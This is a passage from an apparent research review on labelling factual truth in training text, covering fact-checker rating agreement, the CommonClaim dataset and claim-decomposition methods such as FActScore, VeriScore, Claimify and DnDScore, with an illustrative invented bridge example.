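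These scales measure more than the share of claims that are true. A statement could get "Half True" because half of it is wrong, or because it is all accurate but leaves out something important. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) calls such labels ambiguous for composite claims, and adds that a claim can be technically accurate and still mislead. Training a model on "Half True" labels would not teach it to distinguish the two cases.

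The fact-checking organisations also don't usually rate a unit that could be identified from formatting alone. Snopes' *Fact Check Ratings* explains that each fact-check displays a "Claim" statement, and that the rating applies to the specific wording of that statement. Somebody at Snopes picks out the assertion and writes it down before anyone rates it.

### How far fact-checkers agree

Fact-checkers mostly agree about whether a statement is false, but less about how false it is. Markowitz and colleagues compared PolitiFact's ratings of Donald Trump's statements as president with those of *The Washington Post*. For the 109 statements with usable ratings from both, the correlation was 0.451. They agreed almost perfectly on statements that PolitiFact rated "Pants on Fire", and agreement fell steadily towards the middle of the scale. For statements rated "Half True", the number of Pinocchios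 the *Post* gave looked close to random.

One statement in this group was Trump's "I've won awards on environmental protection". The *Post* gave it four Pinocchios. PolitiFact rated it "Half True", because Trump once won a personal award after giving up on a golf course in New York State and donating the land. Both organisations seem to have known the facts, but they disagreed about how much credit Trump should get for them.

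The correlation of 0.451 may understate the agreement, because the *Post*'s database contained only statements with two to four Pinocchios, and a narrow range tends to lower a correlation. Agreement looks stronger on plain truth and falsehood. Of 64 Trump statements that PolitiFact rated "True" or "Mostly True", only one appeared in the *Post*'s list of false or misleading statements.

Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, found a similar pattern on a larger scale. They used software to match 749 Snopes fact-checks with PolitiFact fact-checks of similar claims. The ratings were identical in 521 cases (69.6%). The researchers then went through the other 228 by hand:

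| Reason for the difference | Cases |
|---|---|
| Snopes has finer categories | 98 |
| The checkers focused on different parts of the claim | 59 |
| The claims differed in a key detail | 57 |
| One organisation checked before evidence was available | 13 |
| A real contradiction | 1 |

The 59 differences in focus are the most relevant to mixed passages. Snopes gave a "False" rating to a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay raise. PolitiFact agreed that their salaries had not changed since 2009, but chose "Mostly False" because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up. The 57 differences in detail are hardly disagreements. In one, Snopes confirmed that five people died during the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, and PolitiFact rejected a claim that only one had. Without these 57 cases, the ratings matched in 521 of 692 cases, or about 75%.

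The single contradiction arose because Snopes and PolitiFact interpreted the word "anyone" differently. Ben Carson, an American politician, had written that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should lose their citizenship, and both sites checked whether he had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants and rated the claim "Mostly True", while PolitiFact thought it could include any American and rated it "Mostly False".

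Smaller comparisons give lower figures. Altuncu and colleagues describe one by Chloe Lim, in which PolitiFact and the *Post* agreed on 49 of 77 overlapping fact-checks, and another in which Brazilian organisations agreed on 97 of 142. Such figures depend a lot on how researchers align the rating scales. A preliminary version of Lim's study reported that 14 of 70 statements had received "completely opposite" ratings, which led to headlines saying fact-checkers were bad at their jobs. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, pointed out that no statement in the study had been rated true by one organisation and false by the other. Lim had split each scale in half, so PolitiFact's "Half True" counted as true and the next rating, "Mostly False", counted as false. Four of the 14 statements were ones that PolitiFact rated "Mostly False" and the *Post* gave two Pinocchios.

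Converting graded ratings into true/false labels for training turns small differences of opinion near the cutoff into contradictory labels. Merging the middle ratings into one "mixed" label would remove some of these contradictions, though annotators would still disagree about where "mixed" begins and ends. Annotators would probably agree more often about an ordinary encyclopedia article than about fact-checked political statements, because fact-checkers pick statements that seem doubtful and important, and politicians are often vague on purpose.

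### Sentences

Labelling sentences takes more work. A document with 100 claims, two to a sentence, needs 50 labels, and the annotator still has to read the surrounding text to find out what words like "it" refer to. But the share of units that mix true and false claims falls to about 10%, assuming the claims are independent, and an error affects the label of only one other claim, instead of nine in a paragraph or ninety-nine in a document.

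Researchers who build software for finding claims have often worked with sentences too. Daxenberger, Eger and colleagues (2017), in *What is the Essence of a Claim?*, combined six datasets in which annotators had marked claims in essays, online comments and other texts. The datasets drew the boundaries of a claim differently. For example, only some included an opening word like "therefore". The researchers converted everything to sentences because they thought this was the only way to make the datasets compatible. They counted a sentence as a claim if at least one of its tokens belonged to a claim, and as a non-claim otherwise.

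By this rule, the share of sentences containing a claim ranged from 5.4% in blog posts and other web discussion to 29.6% in student essays. These figures don't measure how much text is checkable, because "claim" in this field means roughly the position that somebody argues for. "The death penalty should be abandoned everywhere" counts, but many plain statements of fact don't. The annotators didn't always agree on that meaning. One dataset of online comments includes the single word "Bastard" as a claim, and another, from Wikipedia discussions, includes "A dot."

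The any-token rule makes sense for finding sentences that deserve a closer look, since including a few extra words does little harm. It would do more harm if used for truth labels, because one false claim would cause the true claims in the same sentence to be labelled false too.

### Sentences that are neither true nor false

Many sentences need a label other than true or false. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, discovered this while looking for prompts that make a language model write falsehoods. They had the model GPT-3 produce "facts" and collected labels for 20,000 of the resulting sentences, a dataset they named CommonClaim. Two people labelled each sentence as true, false or neither, according to what a typical adult would think. The instructions sent several kinds of sentence to "neither":

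- *Contextless:* "Customers enjoy the new system" doesn't identify the system.
- *Vague:* "Rice is a healthier grain than wheat" has no precise enough sense of "healthier". The instructions nevertheless count "Vegetables are healthier than candy" as true.
- *Opinion:* Reasonable people may disagree with "New York City is a wonderful city." "It is good to be kind" is uncontroversial enough to be true.
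- *Not common knowledge:* Most people don't know whether the bumblebee bat is the world's smallest mammal.
- *Incomplete:* "Some interesting facts about ostriches:" is not a full statement.

These rules are sensible, but they rely on judgement. For example, the sentence "If at first you don't succeed, it is best to try again" is neither true nor false under them, but adding "sometimes" before "best" makes it true. The researchers made the task easier by removing sentences with pronouns or numbers before labelling began. This removed many sentences that depend on context, and every sentence that gives a date or a length in figures.

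The two annotators chose the same label for 60.5% of sentences. In 27.7% of cases one chose true or false and the other chose neither, and in 11.7% one chose true and the other false. The final dataset was 60% true, 22% false and 18% neither. A sentence counted as "neither" if both annotators chose that label, or if one chose true and the other false. These true/false disagreements made up almost two-thirds of the "neither" group, and both annotators chose "neither" for only about 6% of the dataset.

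So the "neither" label covers opinions, missing context, obscure facts and disagreement. This may be why classifiers trained on the labels recognised only 19% of "neither" sentences, compared with 44% of false ones and 90% of true ones. A project that labels training text would do better to separate "unknown" from "neither", because someone can look up the bumblebee bat, but research can't settle whether New York is wonderful.

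Using common knowledge as the standard also produces false labels. Annotators labelled "Camels store water in twin bags called humps" true because many people believe it. A model trained on such labels would learn popular opinion, including the misconceptions that truth labels are supposed to remove.

The third label was still useful. Casper and colleagues trained a second model to find prompts that led GPT-3 to write text that a classifier would label false. When the classifier was trained on an older dataset with only true and false labels, the second model drew out violent and abusive text that the classifier labelled false but that made no real claim. With the CommonClaim classifier, it drew out text on political topics that often attract misinformation. The datasets also differed in other ways, so the third label may not fully explain the improvement. When the researchers used ChatGPT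 instead of people to assign the same three labels, the resulting classifier was again easy to exploit.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly criticizes probes, which are small classifiers that try to read from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true. A probe with two possible answers must give one even when the statement is contested, underspecified, or about something that never appeared in the training data.

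Even a sentence with a clear meaning can be hard to label. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), which examines datasets for testing automatic fact-checkers, put examples with ambiguous labels into a separate set. For some of them, the label depended on rounding. If a bridge is 396 metres long, "400 metres" might be true in a travel guide and false in an engineering report. Ambiguous labels and labelling errors were common enough to change which models scored highest.

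### Labelling the Arden bridge passage

The Arden passage is a single paragraph, and an annotator can settle four of its claims from the facts we assumed. The date, the mayor's remark and the scene in Holt's novel are true, and the length is false. If we set aside the prediction itself, the praise for it and the sentence about a wooden bridge, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Whole paragraph | First sentence |
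|---|---|---|
| False if any part is false | False | False |
| Majority | True | Tie |
| Share of true claims | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Separate mixed label | Mixed | Mixed |

The paragraph's score depends on what the annotator counts as a claim. If an annotator assumed that the ten years had passed and also counted the mayor's prediction and the praise for it as false claims, only three of the six claims would be true. The score would drop to 0.5, and the majority would become a tie.

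Those questions don't arise for the first sentence, "The Arden bridge opened in 1932 and is 400 metres long", because it contains only two claims, both easy to check. But it is still mixed, so no single label fits both claims. Under the CommonClaim standard, its label would probably be "neither", since a typical adult has never heard of the bridge.

If the text had read "The Arden bridge opened in 1932. It is 400 metres long", sentence labels would have worked, because one sentence is true and the other is false. The original sentence gives the same information, but not even a comma separates its two claims, so formatting can't be used to divide it into smaller units to label.

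## Splitting text into claims that can be checked alone

To label both halves of "The Arden bridge opened in 1932 and is 400 metres long", an annotator has to rewrite it, because "is 400 metres long" has no subject of its own. Researchers who check language models' answers for errors face the same problem. Since 2023 they have developed a fairly standard procedure for it, often called "decompose-then-verify", in which a language model usually does most of the work. Systems differ in the order of the steps and some leave a few out, but the full procedure looks roughly like this:

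1. *Select* the sentences that contain something checkable. The opening sentence of the Arden passage qualifies. "That was a brilliant forecast" is an opinion, so most newer systems would drop it.
2. *Resolve ambiguity.* The annotator works out which bridge the author means, and whether "long" refers to the whole bridge or only its longest span. We can assume that Arden has one bridge and that the author means all of it.
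3. *Split* the sentence into "The Arden bridge opened in 1932" and "is 400 metres long". This is decomposition.
4. *Add missing context*, which turns the second fragment into "The Arden bridge is 400 metres long". This is decontextualisation. Somebody could extend the bridge one day, so a careful annotator would add the date of the passage too.
5. *Find evidence*, such as a newspaper from 1932 and an engineering survey.
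6. *Verify* each claim against the evidence. The claim about the opening date gets the label "true", and the claim about the length gets the label "false", since the bridge is 300 metres long.
7. *Aggregate* the labels, if the project needs one for a larger unit. Half of the claims in this sentence are true.

A training method that can use claim labels directly doesn't need the last step. The other steps are harder than they look in this example, and researchers have changed most of them over the past three years.

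### From FActScore to Claimify

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, asked three AI systems for short biographies of 183 people. A language model drafted a list of "atomic facts" for each biography, meaning short sentences with one piece of information each, and human annotators revised the lists. Other annotators then looked for each fact in Wikipedia and marked it supported, not supported or irrelevant. The score of a response y is

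f(y) = (number of atomic facts in y that the source supports) / (number of atomic facts in y)

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answered. ChatGPT at the time scored 58.3%. Its sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. That is four times the share in the earlier calculation for sentences, which assumed two claims per sentence and far fewer errors.

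The formula relies on three assumptions: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source never contradicts itself. Biographies and Wikipedia fit these assumptions fairly well, but the researchers found two different counts of a film producer's awards for one film in Wikipedia, one in a table and the other in the text.

"Not supported" also doesn't mean "false". The researchers examined 30 facts that annotators had marked as unsupported, all from PerplexityAI, which searches the web. In seven cases they had to read an entire Wikipedia page to find the problem, often because the page left out something it should have mentioned if it were true. Such an omission is decent evidence against a film role for a well-documented actor, but weak evidence against a claim about an obscure bridge.

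In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. After splitting a response, SAFE rewrites vague references and drops claims that seem irrelevant to the question. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that the relevance check wrongly threw out some checkable claims, while the splitting step extracted everything, even "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number". They also found that SAFE turned one remark about Longwood House into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world.

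VeriScore extracts only claims that describe a single event or state, including the details a reader needs to identify it. The model is given up to three sentences before the one it is splitting and one sentence after, so it can replace pronouns. Three raters compared its claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. The raters were told to pick the list with the most checkable and least uncheckable content, which is what VeriScore's designers were aiming for, so the result is a little less impressive than it looks. VeriScore does seem to distinguish between types of text, finding 2.31 checkable claims per sentence in continuations of non-fiction books and 0.03 in creative stories.

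VeriScore's labels would be a problem in training data, however, because they don't separate false claims from unconfirmed ones. When annotators compared 320 extracted claims with search results, they judged 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. Song and colleagues then merged the last two groups into one "unsupported" category. This is reasonable for scoring a model, since a model probably shouldn't assert things that nobody can confirm. But if a project treated "unsupported" as "false", 94% of its "false" labels should have been "unknown". *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a paper on answers that draw on several documents, keeps the cases separate by having a language model label each claim supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual.

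VeriScore is still in use. *VeriFastScore* (2025) describes a faster version, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs the original procedure with GPT-5.

Ambiguity got a step of its own in Claimify, which Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, developed at Microsoft. It begins by asking a language model whether a sentence contains anything checkable. If only part of the sentence does, the model rewrites it without the rest. The model then looks for two kinds of ambiguity:

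- *Referential:* "They will update the policy next year" doesn't identify the people, the policy or the year.
- *Structural:* If a sentence credits AI with progress in renewable energy and farming at two companies, it could mean both fields at both companies, or one field at each.

The model resolves an ambiguity if a group of readers would probably agree on the meaning from the context. Otherwise Claimify drops the whole sentence, even if part of it is clear. For each model tested, this happened to at most 5.4% of sentences. The last step splits the remaining text into claims and puts inferred context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

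Someone who is only scoring an answer can ignore the dropped sentences, but they remain in training text and need labels too. "Neither" would suit sentences with no checkable content, and "unknown" those the model could not disambiguate.

More recent systems mostly rearrange these steps. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained a fairly small model to do the first four steps, from selecting sentences to adding context, in one pass. Before splitting a sentence, the model identifies relationships such as cause, time order and negation so that the claims can preserve them. If a surfer took a break *because of* a head injury, separate claims about the injury and the break would lose the connection. *ElementCheck* (2026) includes a filter that rates how much each sentence would benefit from splitting and gives low scores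 to sentences that state a single simple fact.

### What makes a good claim

Splitting can go wrong in several ways, and Mitra, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FactLens*, give separate tests for them:

- *Atomicity:* Each claim contains one fact, so an annotator who finds an error knows where it is.
- *Sufficiency:* Each claim includes enough context for somebody to check it alone.
- *Coverage:* Together, the claims include every factual assertion in the original.
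- *Fabrication:* The claims add nothing. If the original gives a sales forecast that depends on growth staying the same, "growth will stay the same" is a fabrication, because the author only stated it as a condition.
- *Redundancy:* The claims don't repeat one another. If one false claim appears three times, a mostly accurate text can look mostly wrong.

Fabrication is probably the most dangerous of these failures for truth labels, because a language model may quietly correct the text. One example in *FactLens* is a sentence that calls Sydney the capital of Australia. A model might extract "Sydney is the capital of New South Wales, Australia", which an annotator would correctly label true. If that label were then applied to the original sentence, the training data would mark a false statement as true. *MedSNIP* (2026), which splits medical answers into claims, therefore instructs the model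 not to correct claims that look wrong.

A system that extracts only the safest claims will rarely fabricate anything, but it will have poor coverage. Metropolitansky and Larson measured both on answers from Microsoft Copilot, comparing Claimify with VeriScore, SAFE and DnD. DnD, from *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024), splits sentences and adds context in a single step.

| Method | Claims tested | Claims that follow from the text | Coverage score |
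|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 62.5 |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 83.7 |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 57.3 |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 56.2 |

A method gets a high coverage score by including checkable information and leaving out uncheckable information. For "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", a good set of claims includes the two numbers and omits "iconic". VeriScore included only 56% of the checkable pieces of information. SAFE included 87% of them but left out only 26% of the uncheckable ones. Claimify included 88% of the checkable pieces and left out 89% of the uncheckable ones. Most of its advantage came from the selection step, and its coverage score fell to 54.4 when that step was removed.

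The same researchers designed Claimify and the tests, and a language model did most of the judging, though they checked samples by hand. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide some outside support in *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment*. They rebuilt five splitting methods on GPT-5.1 and compared the output with human annotators' claims for 600 Wikipedia sentences in four languages. The Claimify version did best by a wide margin, with an average exact-match score of 71.2, against 49.5 for VeriScore and 32.2 for FActScore. But the annotators had started from drafts by a Claimify-style system, which must have raised its score.

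The agreement between annotators may be more informative. For the English sentences, their lists of claims matched 99.3% when partial overlaps counted, but 80.3% when the claims had to be equivalent. So annotators who had edited the same draft agreed more often about what a sentence said than about how to divide it into claims.

### Where splitting should stop

Metropolitansky and Larson use the sentence "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" to show why "atomic" is hard to define. The sentence obviously contains a claim about each state, but an annotator could split the California claim further, into "At least one state has implemented a plastic bag ban", "California has implemented a ban" and "California exists". The idea of one fact per claim gives no reason to stop sooner. Metropolitansky and Larson left atomicity out of their evaluation for this reason, and because earlier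 work had not found that it consistently improves fact-checking.

*CLATTER* (2025) tries to define a stopping point by calling a statement atomic if it can't be broken into smaller factual units with distinct truth values. This doesn't help with the California example, because "California exists" would still be true if California had never banned anything. Splitting too far can also produce nonsense. One of the paper's model decompositions, for a caption about a motorcycle parked by paint-chipped doors, lists "the doors are paint" as a fact.

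*Rule-Based Approaches to Atomic Sentence Extraction* (2026) uses grammar to split sentences instead. Its annotators split 100 complex sentences into two to five parts each. They gave each state or event its own sentence, and separated relative clauses, joined verbs ("sang and danced") and clauses that begin with words like "before" or "although". These rules are easy to follow, but they could turn "The bridge opened before the war began" into two claims that no longer give the order of events.

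The instructions in *PACE* (2026) warn against excessive splitting. They define an atomic fact as something worth storing on its own, not necessarily the shortest possible fragment, and call for keeping closely connected details together. *MedSNIP* splits text differently depending on its type. In consumer health answers, a sentence listing three side effects of a drug becomes three claims. In answers about clinical cases, where one step of reasoning depends on another, each sentence normally stays whole.

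These choices greatly affect the number of claims. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, cite a comparison in which different methods produced 20.2 to 32.9 claims per biography. In the tests by Magomere and colleagues, FActScore's splitting prompt produced an average of 22.9 claims per text, compared with 8.1 for their own system. Many of FActScore's extra claims overlapped or were trivial, such as the claim that February 12, 2025 is a date.

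Trivial claims can also distort an aggregate label. Half of the claims in the opening Arden sentence are true. If an annotator added "The Arden bridge exists" and "The Arden bridge has a length", three-quarters of the claims would be true, although the sentence would be no more accurate.

Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, measure how much a claim contains instead of requiring every claim to be as small as possible:

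atomicity = log₂(number of atomic facts in the claim)

A claim with one fact has atomicity 0, a claim with two has atomicity 1, and a claim with sixteen has atomicity 4. Confusingly, higher atomicity means a less atomic claim. The Arden sentence has atomicity 1, and each of its two claims has atomicity 0. The researchers also use a level of −1 for partly trivial fragments, such as the statement that a poetry collection exists.

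The scale is useful for comparing splitting methods with the software that verifies their claims. Lu and colleagues found that different verifiers were most confident at different levels, and one was most confident on claims with two facts each. But the formula requires a count of atomic facts. The researchers used human-approved facts from the FActScore data as level 0, so the scale depends on where the FActScore annotators chose to stop splitting.

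A more formal answer comes from Pommeret, Gerald and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Atomic Propositions Help Weak Extractors*. They measure the information in a statement by how many possibilities it rules out:

I(φ) = −log₂(share of possible worlds in which φ is true)

Two unrelated statements, A and B, can each be true or false, which gives four possible worlds. "A and B" is true in one of them, so it carries 2 bits of information. A alone is true in two, so it carries 1 bit. "A or B" is true in three, so it carries about 0.4 bits. An annotator can safely cut "A and B" down to A, because that only removes information, but cutting "A or B" down to A would add information that the author never gave. So "The bridge opened in 1932 and is 400 metres long" can be split, while "The bridge opened in 1932 or 1933" has to stay whole. In this logic "if A then B" also has to stay whole, because it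 is equivalent to "B, or not A". This is why the sales forecast's condition can't be a claim.

This gives a clear rule for "and" and "or", but somebody still has to translate the sentence into logic and decide what the basic statements are. In practice, the researchers have a language model split a text for up to five rounds and treat a claim as atomic once the model returns it unchanged. They have only partly checked, by hand, whether the model follows the rule.

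A project that labels training text may not need a general definition. If everything in a sentence is true, one "true" label covers it, however many claims it contains. If something in it is false, the annotator only has to split it until the error is separate from the true claims worth keeping. The Arden sentence needs to be split into only two claims, so the annotator doesn't need to extract "The Arden bridge exists". The annotator still has to check every part before labeling a sentence true, so this reduces writing more than checking.

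### How much context to add back

A claim can be too short to make sense by itself. *FactLens* gives the example "Amanda Bauer attended the University of Cincinnati. The school's nickname is Bearcats." An annotator who sees only the second sentence can't tell which school to look up. Decontextualisation restores the name, giving "The University of Cincinnati's nickname is Bearcats."

Current models are fairly good at splitting text into claims that can be checked alone. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people checked 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misrepresented its answer, but 13 (3.2%) needed surrounding text to make sense.

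Missing context is harder to notice when a claim seems complete. Suppose John Smith says on a podcast about electric vehicles that he supports government regulation, and a system extracts "John Smith supports government regulations". A fact-checker might find Smith opposing regulation of AI and mark the claim false, although the original sentence was accurate. Other claims contain enough context to check despite a vague phrase. For example, "the court" can only mean the US Supreme Court in a claim that the court's decision to halt the Florida recount helped secure Bush's presidency.

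Because of cases like these, Metropolitansky and Larson test a claim's context by writing a second version with as much context as possible, searching for evidence on both, and checking whether the verdict changes. By this test, Claimify's claims had acceptable context about 80.5% of the time, and the other methods' claims 78% to 79%, so about a fifth of the claims from even the best method had a problem. Judging context by reading the claims is also difficult. When Mitra and colleagues compared automatic scores for sufficiency with human ones, the correlations were below 0.15, much weaker than for atomicity.

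Some sentences can't be checked alone because they don't say what period they cover. "The unemployment rate decreased in California" is one example, and it has no ambiguous phrase for Claimify to flag. Metropolitansky and Larson decided against discarding all such sentences because there are so many. A truth-labelling project could at least attach the document's date, although this won't always be the time the author meant.

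A claim needs enough detail to identify its subject, but adding every available detail can make it harder to verify. Gunjal and Durrett discuss a claim that Ann Jansson won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. There is more than one Ann Jansson, so evidence about the wrong one could make a false claim look true. Calling her "the Swedish footballer" identifies her. If the claim also gave her date of birth and club, a wrong birthday could make it false, and fewer documents would confirm all of it.

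Their compromise is the *molecular fact*, which has enough context to stand alone and as little extra information as possible. More precisely, if several versions of a claim are all unambiguous, the annotator should choose the version m with the largest value of

|E(m)|, where E(m) is the set of documents that fully support m

The preferred description is therefore one that sources commonly mention. "Rugby player" is usually better than "former player for the North Queensland Cowboys", as long as it still identifies the right person.

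Nobody can count every supporting document, so the method approximates this rule. A language model decides whether the main subject's name is ambiguous, picks a type of detail that would identify the subject, such as profession or birth year, and rewrites the claim to include it. Gunjal and Durrett tested the method on 726 claims about people who share a name with someone else. An automatic verifier was correct on 68.7% of the bare atomic facts and 74.7% of the rewritten, "molecular" versions. A simple instruction to add context did slightly better, at 76.2%. But in a hand check of 25 claims, about half of the molecular versions had the right amount of context, compared with 16% for the simple instruction and 24% for SAFE's rewriting.

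Molecular facts are a reasonable target, though the existing method often fails to produce them. Metropolitansky and Larson also object that the method relies on the model's recall of people with similar names, and that it makes the model choose a person even when the text doesn't settle who is meant. For truth labels, answering "unknown" in such cases would be better than guessing.

### Which part of the claim the label covers

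Splitting and adding context work against each other. As *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) puts it, splitting divides a sentence into smaller parts, while decontextualisation adds information. Wanner and colleagues show what can go wrong with an invented biography of the film director Quentin Tarantino, which wrongly places the director's career in the 1930s. Splitting one of its sentences produces three claims:

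- He was a director. (True)
- He worked in 1930s cinema. (False)
- He was highly influential in the field of directing. (True)

The pronoun makes all three claims hard to check. But when a model adds context from the sentence, "He was a director" becomes "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", which is false. The claim about influence becomes false in the same way. The same error is now in all three claims, so the annotator can no longer tell which part of the original was wrong.

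Adding context before splitting avoids some of this but causes repetition. If every sentence in a biography is first rewritten to be about "Quentin Tarantino, an American filmmaker", each one yields the claim that Tarantino is an American filmmaker. Counting that true claim every time inflates the score. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) still found that adding context in a separate step before splitting gave the closest match to facts written by people. The facts were compared sentence by sentence, so repetition across a whole document may not have counted against this method.

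Wanner and colleagues propose keeping two versions of every claim, a short one and one with added context. Their verifier, DnDScore, receives both versions and the source document, but must judge only the short claim, using the context to understand what it means. In one example, a model wrote that a wrestler "began his wrestling career", and the added context gave him a wrong alias. The alias made the version with context false, but DnDScore still judged the short claim true. In another, "The sitcom featured Matthew Perry as a lead actor" passed when checked without context, presumably because Perry did star in a sitcom. DnDScore correctly rejected the claim once the context identified the sitcom as *The Matt Payne Show*.

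On biographies from 12 language models, the share of supported claims was 35.9% for DnD's short claims alone, 47.7% for the versions with context, and 51.6% when the verifier saw both. About 17% of the verdicts on short claims changed when the verifier also saw the context, nearly all from unsupported to supported. How context is handled therefore matters a lot, but the researchers had no human labels to compare the verdicts with, so we can't tell which method is most accurate. A more lenient verifier would also have produced higher scores.

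*The Warrant Gap* (2026) addresses the same conflict by scoring each piece of retrieved evidence against the full original claim instead of rewriting the short claims. This avoids inventing context, but the annotator or verifier must keep the whole claim in mind.

Keeping both versions seems especially useful for training data, because the rewritten claim usually isn't in the training text. A dataset could store the original words, the standalone claim, and a label that applies only to the original words:

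| Words in the passage | Standalone claim | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "opened in 1932" | The Arden bridge opened in 1932. | True |
| "is 400 metres long" | The Arden bridge is 400 metres long. | False |

A program that adjusts the training loss token by token could use the left column and leave the loss on the shared subject, "The Arden bridge", unchanged. For control tokens, a developer could train the model on the standalone claims, putting a "true" or "false" token before each one so that every control token covers exactly one claim. But the model would then learn from short, flat statements that an annotator or another model wrote, and it might not connect their labels with ordinary writing.

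## When splitting helps, when it hurts and what it misses

Splitting a text leads to better truth labels only if someone can verify the pieces at least as reliably as the whole. Many projects would use software for this, and several research groups have tested how accurately software verifies units of different sizes. They usually give a program the same text whole and in pieces, combine the results for the pieces into one verdict, and count how often each approach gives the right verdict. This measures whether splitting improves the label on the larger text, but a dataset that stores a label for every claim needs the labels on the pieces to be correct.

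### From whole summaries to parts of sentences

*Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries* (Glover, Fancellu and colleagues, 2022) compared units of text on six datasets of machine-written news summaries. It used a natural language inference model, which estimates the probability that one text follows from another, to decide whether each summary agreed with its article. These models usually learn from pairs of single sentences, so they can perform poorly on long texts.

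The scores below are averages over the six datasets. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on good summaries and the accuracy on bad ones, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Piece of the summary | Evidence from the article | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole summary | Whole article | 72.3% |
| Sentence | Whole article | 76.4% |
| Sentence | Several best-matching sentences | 76.1% |
| Sentence | One best-matching sentence | 75.1% |
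| Part of a sentence | Several best-matching sentences | 73.3% |
| Part of a sentence | One best-matching sentence | 71.4% |

Sentences did best. Splitting them further, with the same evidence, lowered the score by three or four points, perhaps because the software used fairly crude rules to divide them. The advantage over whole summaries depended on the dataset. With the whole article as evidence, sentences scored 76.2% on one dataset, compared with 59.3% for whole summaries, and 69.8% on another, compared with 69.9%.

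A small change to the scoring formula affected accuracy more than the choice between summaries and sentences did. One version subtracted the probability that the article contradicted a sentence from the probability that the article supported it. Removing the subtraction raised accuracy on sentences from 69.0% to 75.1%. So when a project compares two units using one verifier, any difference it finds may come from the verifier's scoring rather than the units.

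### The same biographies with different scores

In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) took 500 biographies from each of 12 language models and changed only the method used to split them into claims. For each method, they calculated the share of claims that Wikipedia supported. The average share ranged from 24.1% to 35.3% depending on the method. For GPT-4's biographies, it ranged from 35.6% to 56.1%.

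Most of this spread came from one bad method, which split sentences by their grammar and then had a language model make the fragments fluent. It turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil", and a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". It was also the only method to rank ChatGPT's biographies above GPT-4's.

The remaining methods all gave scores between 33.0% and 35.3%, although the number of claims they produced varied widely. One produced 20.2 claims per biography and another produced 43.5, yet both gave an average score of 33.0%. So finer splitting doesn't have to change the score, at least if the extra claims are about as accurate as the rest.

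Wanner and colleagues recommend checking each claim against the sentence it came from, and discarding any claim that sentence doesn't support, before looking for outside evidence. Between 86.0% and 98.1% of the claims passed, depending on the method. The filter raised every method's average score, but the gap between the highest and lowest only shrank from 11.2 points to 10.4. It would still be useful for truth labels, because it should remove claims in which the splitter has corrected an error in the text.

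### Why the experiments disagree

The most detailed attempt to explain the mixed results comes from Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*. They tested three splitting methods on short claims and on longer answers from chatbots. Every claim got its own search for evidence, and the program combined the scores with a harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply. These are some of the balanced accuracies, in percent, with the splitting prompts named after the systems they come from:

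| Text | Verifier | Unsplit | VeriScore | WiCE | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| Wikipedia claims | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

On the Wikipedia claims, two of the three methods slightly helped AlignScore, the weaker verifier, and all three hurt MiniCheck. On the longer answers, two of the methods slightly helped MiniCheck. FActScore's prompt, which produces the most claims, lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by more than seven points.

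Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Simple claims are easier to verify than complicated ones, but every extra claim brings another chance of a bad split or a misleading search result. In their notation, the gain from splitting is

A(k_d) × (1 − E) − A(k_o) × (1 − e_r)

where A(k) is the verifier's accuracy on text of complexity k, k_o is the complexity of the original, and k_d is the average complexity of the pieces. The chance that a search goes wrong is e_r for the unsplit text, and E is the combined chance of error from splitting and from all the searches.

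Suppose e_r is 5% and E is 15%. Splitting would raise overall accuracy from 57% to 68% for a weak verifier that gets 60% of whole texts and 80% of pieces right. It would lower overall accuracy from about 81% to 77% for a strong verifier that gets 85% of whole texts and 90% of pieces right. These figures are invented, and Hu and colleagues didn't measure the two kinds of error separately.

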